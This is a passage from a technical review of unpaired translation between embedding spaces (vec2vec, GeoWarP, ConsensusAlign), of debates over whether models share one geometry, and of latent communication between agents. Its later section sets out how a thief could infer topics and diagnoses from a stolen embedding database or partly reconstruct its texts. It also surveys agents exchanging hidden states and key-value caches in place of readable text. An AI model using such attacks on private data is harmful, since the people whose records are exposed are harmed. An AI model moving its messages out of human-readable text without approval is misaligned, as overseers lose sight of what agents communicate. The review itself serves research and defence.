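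Reporting the best run is reasonable only if users can also identify it, and without matched pairs they can't do so by comparing accuracy. Unless some other measure separates good runs from bad ones, the average over seeds better predicts the result they will get.

### From photographs to captions

Encoders trained on similar text unsurprisingly arrange passages in similar ways. There is much less reason to expect a vision model trained only on images to arrange photographs the way a language model arranges their captions. Schnaus and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven vision models and three language models on COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. They fitted each map on the photographs from one half of the training set and the captions from the other half, so no photograph's own caption was in the data.

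The mean FOSCTTM was 0.154 for GeoWarP and 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while vec2vec stayed close to chance. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, reached 0.0006. With 40,504 test photographs, GeoWarP ranks on average about 6,200 wrong captions ahead of the right one, and CLIP about 24. GeoWarP therefore does much better than chance but is too inaccurate to look up the caption of a particular photograph.

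Image-to-text translation without matched examples has mostly recovered the general subject of a picture. Schnaus and colleagues used the translated embeddings to classify photographs by the closest class description, much as ASIF does. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 47.4% over the model pairs, compared with 10% for random guessing. The right class was among the top five predictions for 30.1% of the images in CIFAR-100 and 26.5% in a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 5% for random guessing.

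In another demonstration, Schnaus and colleagues trained an image generator on photographs alone, using image embeddings as input. They then replaced those embeddings with translated captions. The pictures usually showed the right kind of object and scene but often lacked details from the caption.

Schnaus and colleagues tested whether the method depends on the similarity between the two halves of COCO by combining COCO photographs with captions from a different dataset, written for other pictures. The mean FOSCTTM rose from 0.154 to 0.236, but most model pairs did about as well as before. However, both datasets consist of photographs and texts that describe photographs. Most text on the web doesn't describe anything visible, and the researchers expect it to be harder to align.

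A few matched examples improve the result a lot. For one pair of models, GeoWarP with up to 20 matched examples had an error 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method with the same examples. With 1,000 examples, an ordinary Procrustes fit's error was nearly as low as GeoWarP's.

### When the geometry is similar enough

Success depended strongly on how similar the two spaces were. Across the model pairs and four captioned datasets, linear CKA explained 73% of the variation in GeoWarP's error, compared with 18% to 40% for three other similarity scores. CKA can help explain why some pairs fail, but computing it requires matched inputs. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough.

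The same pattern held in other sciences, where CKA explained 69% of the variation. One test used 2,407 blood cells, each measured for both gene activity and DNA accessibility. GeoWarP matched the two sets of measurements with a mean error (FOSCTTM) of 0.089, compared with 0.121 for SCOT+, which was built for this task. Another test matched brain scans from eight people who had looked at photographs. GeoWarP's error was 0.033, compared with 0.035 for a specialised method, but this difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. Both tests are easier than matching images with captions in one respect, because the two sides measure the same cells or the same kind of brain response.

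GeoWarP, however, did no better than chance at matching microscope images of tumour tissue with medical scans, or recordings of brain activity with words. Each dataset had fewer than 200 test pairs, so the scores are imprecise, but they give no sign of a usable match.

### Pooling several encoders

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) show in *From Pairwise to Collective* that much of GeoWarP's error on COCO comes from the search, not from a lack of shared geometry. They repeated the experiment on the same 21 model pairs with five seeds each, for 105 fits, and counted a fit as failed if its FOSCTTM was above 0.05. GeoWarP failed in 68 fits, while their own method, ConsensusAlign, failed in none. The mean error was 0.1457 with GeoWarP and 0.0099 with ConsensusAlign.

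ConsensusAlign uses paired data within each collection of images or texts, which the other methods ignore. Running seven vision encoders on a photograph gives seven vectors known to belong together, and running three text encoders on a text gives three. Producing these pairs takes only computing time, but they don't show which text belongs to which photograph.

To pool the vision encoders, Yin and colleagues join the seven vectors of each photograph end to end and compress the result to 768 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They do the same for the texts. Wasserstein Procrustes then finds a single orthogonal map $C$ between the two pools. The map from vision encoder $v$ to text encoder $\ell$ is

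$$W_{v\ell}=Q_v\,C\,R_\ell^\top,$$

where $Q_v$ and $R_\ell$ are Procrustes fits from each encoder into its own pool. These two fits use the known pairs, so they need no search. In use, only the two encoders and one matrix are necessary. The whole procedure took 36.0 minutes for all 21 model pairs, against 35.9 minutes for a single GeoWarP fit.

The table compares the methods using results from Yin and colleagues' own runs. The last column gives average accuracy on ten image classification datasets for 12 of the model pairs. MUSE is the adversarial method that Conneau and colleagues developed for word translation.

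| Method | FOSCTTM | Failed fits (of 105) | Classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 | 3.2 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, then Wasserstein Procrustes | 0.467 | 103 | 3.3 |
| MUSE | 0.431 | 105 | 3.5 |
| VecMap | 0.335 | 105 | 3.5 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 | 6.2 |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 | 10.9 |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.010 | 0 | 19.6 |
| Procrustes fit with 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 | 24.7 |

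The last row gives an estimate of how well a rotation can perform with these encoders when the pairs are known, and ConsensusAlign achieves most of that performance. It is still far less precise than CLIP. On average, about 400 wrong captions rank ahead of the right one, and 12.1% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes is well above chance but of little practical use.

Pooling probably helps because combining several encoders dilutes the peculiarities of each. The CKA between the two pools was 0.73, while individual pairs of models ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. But the search method still matters. When Yin and colleagues applied mini-vec2vec to the same pools, 94 of 105 fits failed.

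The approach also worked between languages. The mean error was 0.0018 with five English and five Chinese text encoders and 30,000 sentences per language from TED talks, none of them translations of one another. In one run, the correct Chinese sentence ranked first for 89.5% of the English sentences, compared with 92.9% for a fit on true translation pairs.

ConsensusAlign's new pooled fits failed on two smaller datasets, with about 8,000 and 15,000 captioned photographs before splitting, giving mean errors of 0.36 and 0.31. Reusing the map $C$ from COCO reduced both errors to about 0.015, so the small datasets could be aligned with a map learned from a larger one. Adding unsuitable encoders to the pool can also ruin the fit, though giving less weight to encoders that are inconsistent with the rest prevented this in the tests. Pooling also requires the original inputs, so someone who has stolen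 only a database of embeddings can't run the six additional encoders on the documents.

### How to recognise a wrong map without pairs

The obvious way to judge a map is by the objective that the search optimizes. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that maps with high values of their objective, $J$, tended to give good stitches, so they could choose among 50 restarts without pairs. Conneau and colleagues used average cosine similarity in a similar way for word translation.

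The objective is less reliable between images and text. Yin and colleagues compared failed GeoWarP maps with the good maps that pooling had produced for the same models. The good map had the better objective in 44 of the 48 failures that had captured some structure, so the search had missed a better solution that more searching might have found. But the good map had the better objective in only 2 of the 17 failures close to chance. In the rest, the objective ranked the wrong map higher. That may be why running four shorter fits per model pair and keeping the one with the best objective still left 65 failures out of 105.

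One proposed way to check a map from one vision encoder to one text encoder is to see whether maps between other encoders produce the same matches. The reasoning is that good maps should agree because they reflect the same content, while wrong maps tend to be wrong in different ways. We use the 12 encoder pairs that include neither of the two being checked, with a separately fitted map for each pair. We take 5,000 photographs and 5,000 texts, average the 12 maps' similarity scores for every photograph-text pair, and compute the best one-to-one assignment. We then compute the assignment from the map being checked and count how many photographs get the same text in both. Two random assignments would agree on about 1 in 5,000 photographs.

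Yin and colleagues tested this on 161 maps, of which 124 were wrong. A randomly chosen good map had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 97.4% of the time, and a better objective value 87.3% of the time.

This makes agreement a good way to rank maps, but it doesn't give a cutoff that works everywhere. Yin and colleagues used COCO's true pairs to choose a cutoff of 0.0207. It separated good from bad maps between English and Chinese, but on a combination of three captioned datasets it rejected 13 of 20 good ones. The check also takes longer than the alignment, and the reference maps alone took 136 minutes. Because the reference maps share training data and sometimes models, they could in principle all be wrong in the same way.

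The check did detect two complete failures. On radiology images with their captions, and on molecules with their descriptions, both GeoWarP and ConsensusAlign ended at chance, and agreement was close to the random level. In both cases, the wrong maps scored better on the objective than the maps Yin and colleagues had fitted with true pairs, so more restarts would not help with such data.

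## Do separately trained models share one geometry?

Translation without paired examples works only if two models arrange their inputs in nearly the same shape. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed a general reason why they might. They conjecture that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of the world, whatever the architecture, training objective or kind of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here the shadows are images and texts, and the objects are the events in the world that produced them.

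### The evidence for convergence

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues take each input, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in both latent spaces, and count how many are on both lists. With $N_k^X(i)$ and $N_k^Y(i)$ as the two lists for input $i$, the *mutual nearest-neighbour score* over $n$ inputs is

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks placed many of the same images close together, while weak models differed from the rest in various ways. The paper then compared vision models with language models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's nearest neighbours among the images.

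The highest agreement score between images and text was only 0.16. With ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned images, the settings that later work adopted from this study, that means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

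### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that could cause convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training a model on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models can get closer to the best possible representation, if one exists, while small models fall short of it in different ways. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further. These pressures are reasons to expect some convergence, but they don't predict how much.

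For an idealised world, the argument is more exact. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and images and texts are two codes that each give every event its own symbol. Many encoders learn by *contrastive training*, in which they learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the dot product of two embeddings then equals the *pointwise mutual information* of the two observations, plus a constant:

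$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c.$$

$P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur within the same short window. If each has a probability of 1% and they occur together with a probability of 0.5%, the ratio $P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))$ is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, the logarithm is 0.

Since both codes describe the same events, these probabilities are the same for images and texts. The dot products therefore agree up to the constant, which cancels when we compute distances. If all distances agree, a rotation or reflection followed by a shift maps one space exactly onto the other. Centring both spaces removes the shift, so in this idealised world an orthogonal map would translate perfectly between them.

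Real images and captions each capture only part of the information about an event. No photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption leaves out most of what its photograph shows. Huh and colleagues expect the information shared by both kinds of data to set an upper limit on alignment. In line with this, more detailed captions aligned better with the images they described.

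### What a translation adds to a similarity score

Huh and colleagues mention that convergence might make it possible to find mappings between models without paired data. Jha and colleagues make a stronger claim, which they call the strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that for text the shared structure can be learned and used to translate between models without any pairs. This could be false even if models do share a geometry, for example if that geometry were so symmetrical that many matchings fitted it equally well.

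A similarity score needs paired inputs and gives one number for the whole set, while a translation gives a vector for each input that we can check individually. If the translated vectors can be used to identify the right text among thousands, the two spaces must agree in enough detail to tell individual texts apart, which an average score can't show.

A successful translation between two encoders doesn't show that models are converging, because convergence is a trend across models of increasing ability and the translation tests only those two. It also doesn't show that either model uses the information the translation preserves.

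Good translation between two models also doesn't show that they break the world down into the same concepts, as Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. They found that training for good translation did not reliably make the two models' features match one to one, and that matching the features did not reliably give good translation.

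They also report that on real embeddings, training without pairs failed to match individual inputs, although pairing as little as 1% of the data fixed this. The failure seems to conflict with the success of vec2vec and GeoWarP. The likely reason is that the unpaired objectives that failed compared only the overall distributions and the results of round trips, whereas vec2vec and GeoWarP also compare the similarities between points within each space, which helps prevent translations that mix up individual inputs.

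### Larger models can look more alike by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić challenge the evidence for convergence, arguing that many similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have no real relationship.

One cause is width. Two sets of independent random vectors with $d_X$ and $d_Y$ dimensions have small accidental correlations when measured on $n$ inputs. If each coordinate has variance 1, the squared entries of their cross-covariance matrix sum to $d_Xd_Y/(n-1)$ on average. If both sets have width $d$, linear CKA is therefore about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 dimensions, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. Real representations spread less evenly over their dimensions, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still favours wide models. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score is $k/(n-1)$,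 regardless of width.

The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption belongs to which image, recompute the scores for all pairs of layers, and take the highest. The shuffle has to be the same for every layer. Repeating this many times shows how high the reported number can get without any real relationship. They set a threshold $\tau$ that a score from unrelated data exceeds at most 5% of the time, and rescale the observed score $s$:

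$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big).$$

Suppose a small pair of models has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.12, while a large pair has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. The large pair seems twice as similar, but both calibrated scores are about 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image-text comparison on 204 pairs of models. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language models' ability. The last row is for a variant of CKA that uses only near neighbours.

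| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Model size therefore accounted for most of the apparent convergence in the global scores, though correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are still consistent with a weaker trend. The trend in neighbour agreement remained after calibration. A version of CKA that gives weight only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so distances did not match even between nearby inputs. Comparisons of video with text showed the same pattern.

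The researchers therefore propose a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other. It is weaker because two spaces with the same geometry also have the same neighbours, but spaces with the same neighbours can differ in geometry. The calibration shows whether the agreement exceeds chance, but nobody knows what score would count as full convergence.

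### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain the contrast between the two.

To separate them, they needed a global score that ignores exact distances, so they used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the tree links 0 to 1 and 1 to 3. If the last point moves to 10, the tree still links the same points, although one link has grown from 2 to 9. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

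After calibration, this score also generally rose with model ability. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depended on how well the models agreed on its length:

$$w=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{t}\Big).$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two spaces, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. As the researchers made the test stricter, the scores fell and the trend flattened for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

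The distinction is useful, but both halves of this conclusion need caution. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so the "global" score partly measures local agreement. The stricter tests heavily penalize small differences in length. At $t=0.01$, the middle of the three highlighted settings, a 10% difference reduces a link's weight to less than a ten-thousandth, so failing this test doesn't mean that the distances are very different.

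*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why models agree more on which inputs are neighbours than on the distances between them. It assumes that each input has a few attributes out of a long list, and that a model represents the input as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. In this account, models agree on which attributes an input has, but each model has its own directions and weights.

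Suppose a cat and a dog share three of their four attributes (animal, furry, four-legged), while a cat and an eagle share only "animal". If all attribute directions are at right angles and every weight is 0.5, the dot product is 0.75 for cat and dog, and 0.25 for cat and eagle. A second model might give "animal" a weight of 0.8, "furry" 0.4 and "four-legged" 0.3. The dot products are then 0.89 and 0.64. The dog is still closer to the cat than the eagle is, but the distances have changed a lot.

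Several findings support this account. Sparse features extracted from two models often matched better than the original vectors did, and subtracting each model's average vector consistently improved alignment. Representations of common words also matched better across models than those of rare words, as expected if a word's representation gets less noisy with more examples.

Bangachev and colleagues also dispute part of the explanation based on width. They argue that some of the extra similarity between wider models is real, because wider models have more room to keep attribute directions nearly at right angles, which makes their similarities more accurate. This is plausible, and they found that attribute directions did overlap less in wider models. But it doesn't undermine the calibration, which estimates the chance level by shuffling the models' own vectors and doesn't assume that those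 vectors look like random noise.

### Why can one rotation still translate well?

Both mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP translate between text encoders almost perfectly with a map that is at least close to a rotation. Rotations preserve distances, so this seems to conflict with the poor agreement between distances. This is partly because the studies compared different models. The calibrated scores come from vision models paired with language models, whereas the best translations connect text encoders. Also, two particular encoders can have very similar geometry even if larger models aren't more alike in general.

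A rotation can also find the right text when distances differ considerably between the two spaces. Suppose each vector in the receiver's space is $0.8$ times the rotated sender vector plus $0.6$ times a vector specific to the receiver, where all vectors have length 1 and the receiver-specific vectors are at right angles to each other and to everything the models share. Two texts with a cosine of 0.75 in the sender's space then have a cosine of only $0.8^2\times0.75=0.48$ in the receiver's space, which puts them 44% further apart. But the first text's rotated vector has a cosine of 0.8 with its true match and only $0.8\times0.75=0.6$ with the other text, so the true match ranks first.

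Two spaces can therefore fail a strict test of distances and still allow accurate retrieval, even with perfect top-1 accuracy. But agreement on neighbours doesn't guarantee that one rotation will work, because two models can have the same clusters and arrange them differently. A single map can fit everywhere only if the clusters are also arranged in broadly the same way.

### When equal outputs force a linear match

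For some models, a theorem explains why a linear map can connect two latent spaces. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that choose among possible answers $y$ for an input $x$ with probabilities

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last-layer representation, a vector of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for each answer $y$. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, with the next token as the answer. So do ordinary classifiers and some contrastively trained encoders.

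The theorem applies to two models, $(f,g)$ and $(f',g')$, that have the same $M$ and whose probabilities match for every answer on every input. It also requires a *diversity condition*, which says that there are $M+1$ answers $y_0,\dots,y_M$ for which the $M$ differences $g(y_i)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, and that the same holds for $g'$. An invertible matrix $A$ then relates the two representations, with $f(x)=A f'(x)$ for every input $x$.

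The proof is short. Dividing the probability of $y_i$ by that of $y_0$ cancels the sum in the denominator. Since both models give the same ratio, taking logarithms leaves

$$\big(g(y_i)-g(y_0)\big)\cdot f(x)=\big(g'(y_i)-g'(y_0)\big)\cdot f'(x).$$

There is one such equation for each $i$ from 1 to $M$. With the differences as the columns of the matrices $L$ and $L'$, they combine into

$$L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x).$$

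The diversity condition ensures that both matrices are invertible, and $A=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top$ is the same for every input.

GPT-2 can easily meet the condition, since it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A ten-class image classifier with 512 final features has too few classes to meet it.

The theorem allows $A$ to stretch the space, so it doesn't by itself explain why a rotation is often enough. But many encoders scale every embedding to length 1. If both models do this, $A$ must preserve the length of every embedding, so it must be orthogonal if the embeddings cover enough directions.

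Separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, so Roeder and colleagues tested how close real models come to a linear match. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate best and gives an average correlation of 1 for a perfect linear match. Pairs of small contrastive image models became more linearly related with more training, more data and greater width. Four sizes of GPT-2 were closer to a linear match in their last layer than in three earlier layers, as the theorem suggests. But the GPT-2 models differ in width and in their predictions, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions and the result supports it only indirectly.

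### Why nearly equal outputs may not be enough

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that models with *almost* equal outputs, as measured by a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, need not have *almost* linearly related representations.

This happens because the divergence gives little weight to unlikely answers, while the proof depends on their probabilities. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of almost 1 for the same photograph. One gives "dog" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "truck" 1 in 100 million, and the other swaps those two probabilities. The divergence is only about 0.0009. But the logarithm of the ratio of the "dog" probability to the "truck" probability is 9.2 in the first model and −9.2 in the second, so the two models place this cat quite differently in relation to dogs and trucks.

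Nielsen and colleagues construct such models by shuffling which input cluster and answer vector belong to each class. Lengthening the answer vectors makes both models more confident without changing the inputs' representations. As the length grew from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. Two models can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have representations that no linear map connects.

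They found something similar in two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations in the last layer. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was 0.55. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. This shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee matching representations, but the networks' outputs also differed, with a divergence of about 1.1. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also forces arbitrary choices about which classes are neighbors, and a wider layer would leave more room to avoid them.

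A stricter measure of closeness, defined by Nielsen and colleagues, does give a guarantee. It compares logarithms of probabilities, so unlikely answers count too. Under some further conditions, if this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between two $M$-dimensional representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, after allowing for the linear maps in the theorem. The guarantee is only informative when $2M\epsilon$ is below 1. With two dimensions, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. With 768 dimensions, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.00065.

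On a simple artificial task, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. Scale may therefore help in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why. It also covers only the last layer, and extending it to the middle layers, where stitches usually join two networks, is an open problem.

### What is the shared geometry about?

Having exactly the same geometry would not determine what two models' representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on the *disjunction problem*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person was never mistaken. For the second case to count as an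 error, something beyond correlation must determine that the state is about dogs.

Similarity scores compare only patterns of correlation, so they can't show what a vector means, and neither can translation. If two encoders both mistake badly lit horses for dogs in the same way, their vectors translate perfectly whether they mean "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse".

Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. Some versions of this view tie function to biological evolution, which would exclude AI models. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from success and failure can also give a state its function. Finding out what an activation represents would then require studying which later parts of the network use it, and for what task.

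They also treat the calibration results as a practical example of the disjunction problem. The connection is loose, because calibration removes chance agreement, while the disjunction problem remains even when the correlation is real and perfect.

The objection doesn't affect the modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, that models converge on the same statistics of their data. Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis can be read this way. They dispute the further inference that because models are similar, they are discovering the structure of reality itself.

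Ramidi and Scharp reject that step too, although they accept that separately trained models share a geometry. They point out that the common structure could come from the algorithms that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from the environments on Earth. Nearly all training data are texts people wrote and pictures people chose to take, so models could share a structure because they all learned from what humans tend to pay attention to.

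## What information can pass between models through a translated latent space?

Someone who steals a database of embeddings only needs to work out what the documents said, without settling what the vectors represent. Jha and colleagues measured how much of that content a thief could recover with vec2vec, their translator that learns without matched examples. Language models can also share internal states on purpose, so that one model builds on another's work without reading a written message.

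### Guessing topics and diagnoses

The simplest attack requires only a list of possible labels. The attacker translates a stolen vector into the receiving model's space, encodes every label with that model, and picks the labels whose embeddings are closest to the translated vector. Jha and colleagues tested this on 800 tweets with 19 possible topics, allowing one guess per tweet. They also tested it on 8,192 patient records with 2,673 possible disease descriptions, allowing ten guesses per record and counting a success if at least one was right.

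They used two baselines. The naive one compares the stolen vectors with the receiver's labels without translating them. The ideal one encodes the documents and the labels with the same encoder, which in the table is the receiver. A thief without the documents can't do this. The table gives the range of success rates over the 14 directions between encoders with different backbones and the six between encoders with the same backbone.

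| Data | Backbones | Naive | vec2vec | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | different | 4–22% | 24–37% | 24–34% |
| Tweets | same | 16–36% | 26–38% | 28–34% |
| Patient records | different | 3–20% | 9–36% | 76–100% |
| Patient records | same | 40–98% | 36–90% | 96–100% |

On tweets, the topic can be inferred from the translated vectors about as well as from the receiver's own vectors, and in several translation directions even better. Translation can't add information about a tweet, so this is probably because the test is crude. It picks the topic label nearest to the vector, which is correct only about a third of the time even with the receiver's own vectors.

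Translation loses most of the information about diseases in patient records. Between different backbones, the average success rate is 20%, compared with 9% for the naive baseline and 89% for the ideal one. Jha and colleagues write that attribute inference on translations "consistently outperforms" the naive baseline, but of the 14 translation directions between different backbones, one only tied with it and one fell slightly below it.

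Translation lowered the success rate in all six directions between encoders with the same backbone. From GTE to E5, for example, the rate fell from 63% to 37%. Jha and colleagues call these results comparable to the naive baseline, which understates the loss. An attacker who suspected that the two encoders were related would do better to use the embeddings without translating them.

### Reconstructing the text

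The more ambitious attack is *inversion*, which tries to recover the text itself. Jha and colleagues applied an existing inversion method, which works with any encoder one can run, to translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. They then showed the language model GPT-4o each original email next to its reconstruction and asked whether the reconstruction leaked any information about the original. For some pairs of encoders, the answer was yes for as many as 80% of the emails. On tweets, the highest figure was 67%.

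This test is very lenient, because the judge could answer only yes or no and a single correct detail was enough for a yes. Jha and colleagues don't report how often the judge said yes to a reconstruction of a different email, which would show how often a vague sentence about office business passes by chance. The 80% is also the best result among many pairs, and with 50 emails its margin of error is about 11 points either way.

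The published examples are garbled but recognisable. An email with the subject line "Enron Bashing on Frontline" became a sentence about emails discussing an "NROn" employee's complaint to the public. A list of trades addressed to John became a remark that future transactions may await "John G". A notice that an expense report was ready for approval became one about an upcoming expense statement. Jha and colleagues also found company names, dates, financial information and lunch orders in the reconstructions. Nobody could restore an email from these reconstructions, but a thief could use them to sort thousands of emails by subject and decide which ones deserve more effort.

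Jha and colleagues tested no defence, but their results suggest which defences would help. Multiplying every stored vector by a secret rotation would not stop this attack, because it leaves all similarities between the vectors intact. Random noise would blur the similarities, but the database's owner needs them to search it. Experiments are needed to find how much noise would stop the translator without ruining the search. A small database offers some protection, since vec2vec failed with 10,000 stolen vectors. However, Dar's linear method later succeeded with about 26,000 passages per encoder, so the safe size may be shrinking. Keeping the vectors as secret as the documents avoids the problem.

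Translation also has harmless uses. Jha and colleagues encoded captions with Granite, which has never processed an image, translated the embeddings into CLIP's space, and used them to search CLIP's embeddings of 5,000 photographs. The matching photograph was among the first 16 results for 23% of the captions, compared with 75% when CLIP encoded the captions itself and 0.3% for random guessing.

### Why language models might skip text

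Many systems now divide a task among several *agents*, which are language models with different roles, such as planner and critic. The agents normally exchange written messages. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods that send internal states instead, an approach called *latent communication*.

Communicating in text takes extra computation, because the sender has to generate its message one token at a time and the receiver then has to process every token again. Text also loses information. When a model picks its next token, it discards the alternatives and their probabilities. Liu estimates that one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while the numbers in one hidden state take up more than 40,000 bits.

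That comparison exaggerates the advantage. The 40,000 bits measure storage capacity, much of which may hold nothing the receiver can use, and a written message also has many tokens. The advantage has to be measured by how much the receiver's answers improve.

### What a model can send

A transformer looks up each token's starting vector, called its input embedding, in a table. Each layer updates this vector, and the result is called a *hidden state*. The final layer's hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. An agent can therefore send input embeddings, hidden states, or next-token probabilities.

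**Input embeddings.** CIPHER sends an average of the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by each token's probability. The receiver gets some information about the sender's uncertainty, but none about its intermediate steps. Two copies of the same model need no alignment because they share an embedding table.

A model can send another model hidden states from a middle layer, as in the activation communication that Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li proposed in 2025, or from its last layer. A middle-layer state fits most naturally into a middle layer of the receiver, where a stitch can convert it if the models differ. A last-layer state has to be converted into something that resembles an input embedding. Interlat trains a module to do this, so the module depends on the models it was trained with.

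**Key-value caches.** In each layer, a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a *key* and a *value*. To process a new token, the layer computes a *query* vector $q$ and combines the values $v_i$ of the earlier tokens according to how well their keys $k_i$ match it:

$$\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. The model stores all keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This cache is its working memory of everything it has read and written so far. A receiver that gets a usable cache can continue as though it had read the text itself. But the cache is large, and aligning it takes a map for every layer, with keys and values usually handled separately.

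Cache-to-Cache, which Tianyu Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, sends one model's key-value cache to a different model. Both models read the same input. A trained network then projects the sender's cache into the receiver's space and merges it with the receiver's own cache.

### A shared space for caches

*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (Dery, Yahav and colleagues, 2026) gives each model two adapters, one to convert its cache into a shared space and one to convert shared vectors back. Ten models need 20 adapters, whereas direct translation between every ordered pair would need 90.

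In training, the sender reads the first $s$ tokens of a text, usually 128, and the receiver has to predict the rest from the translated cache. If $C_i$ is the sender's cache, $A_i$ its adapter into the shared space and $B_j$ the receiver's adapter out of it, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t>s}\log p_j\big(x_t \,\big|\, B_j(A_i(C_i(x_{1:s}))),\; x_{s+1:t-1}\big).$$

This method applies task-loss matching to caches and keeps both models frozen. Dery and colleagues also tried adding direct matching, but it made the predictions worse.

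Dery and colleagues trained their small models, with 100 to 400 million parameters, from scratch using the architecture of Google's Gemma 2. Some pairs were fine-tuned from the same parent, such as a Spanish specialist and a Russian specialist. In the test of that pair, the sender read the beginning of a text in one language and the receiver continued it in the other. Other models started from different random weights, so they belong to separate lineages by the definition used here, although they shared an architecture, a vocabulary and a mix of training data.

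For two such models with 200 million parameters, the table gives the loss in predicting the rest of the text. Lower is better.

| Cache the receiver used | Receiver: seed 1 | Receiver: seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 3.089 | 3.117 |
| The other model's, unchanged | 4.941 | 3.967 |
| The other model's, through linear maps | 3.090 | 3.110 |
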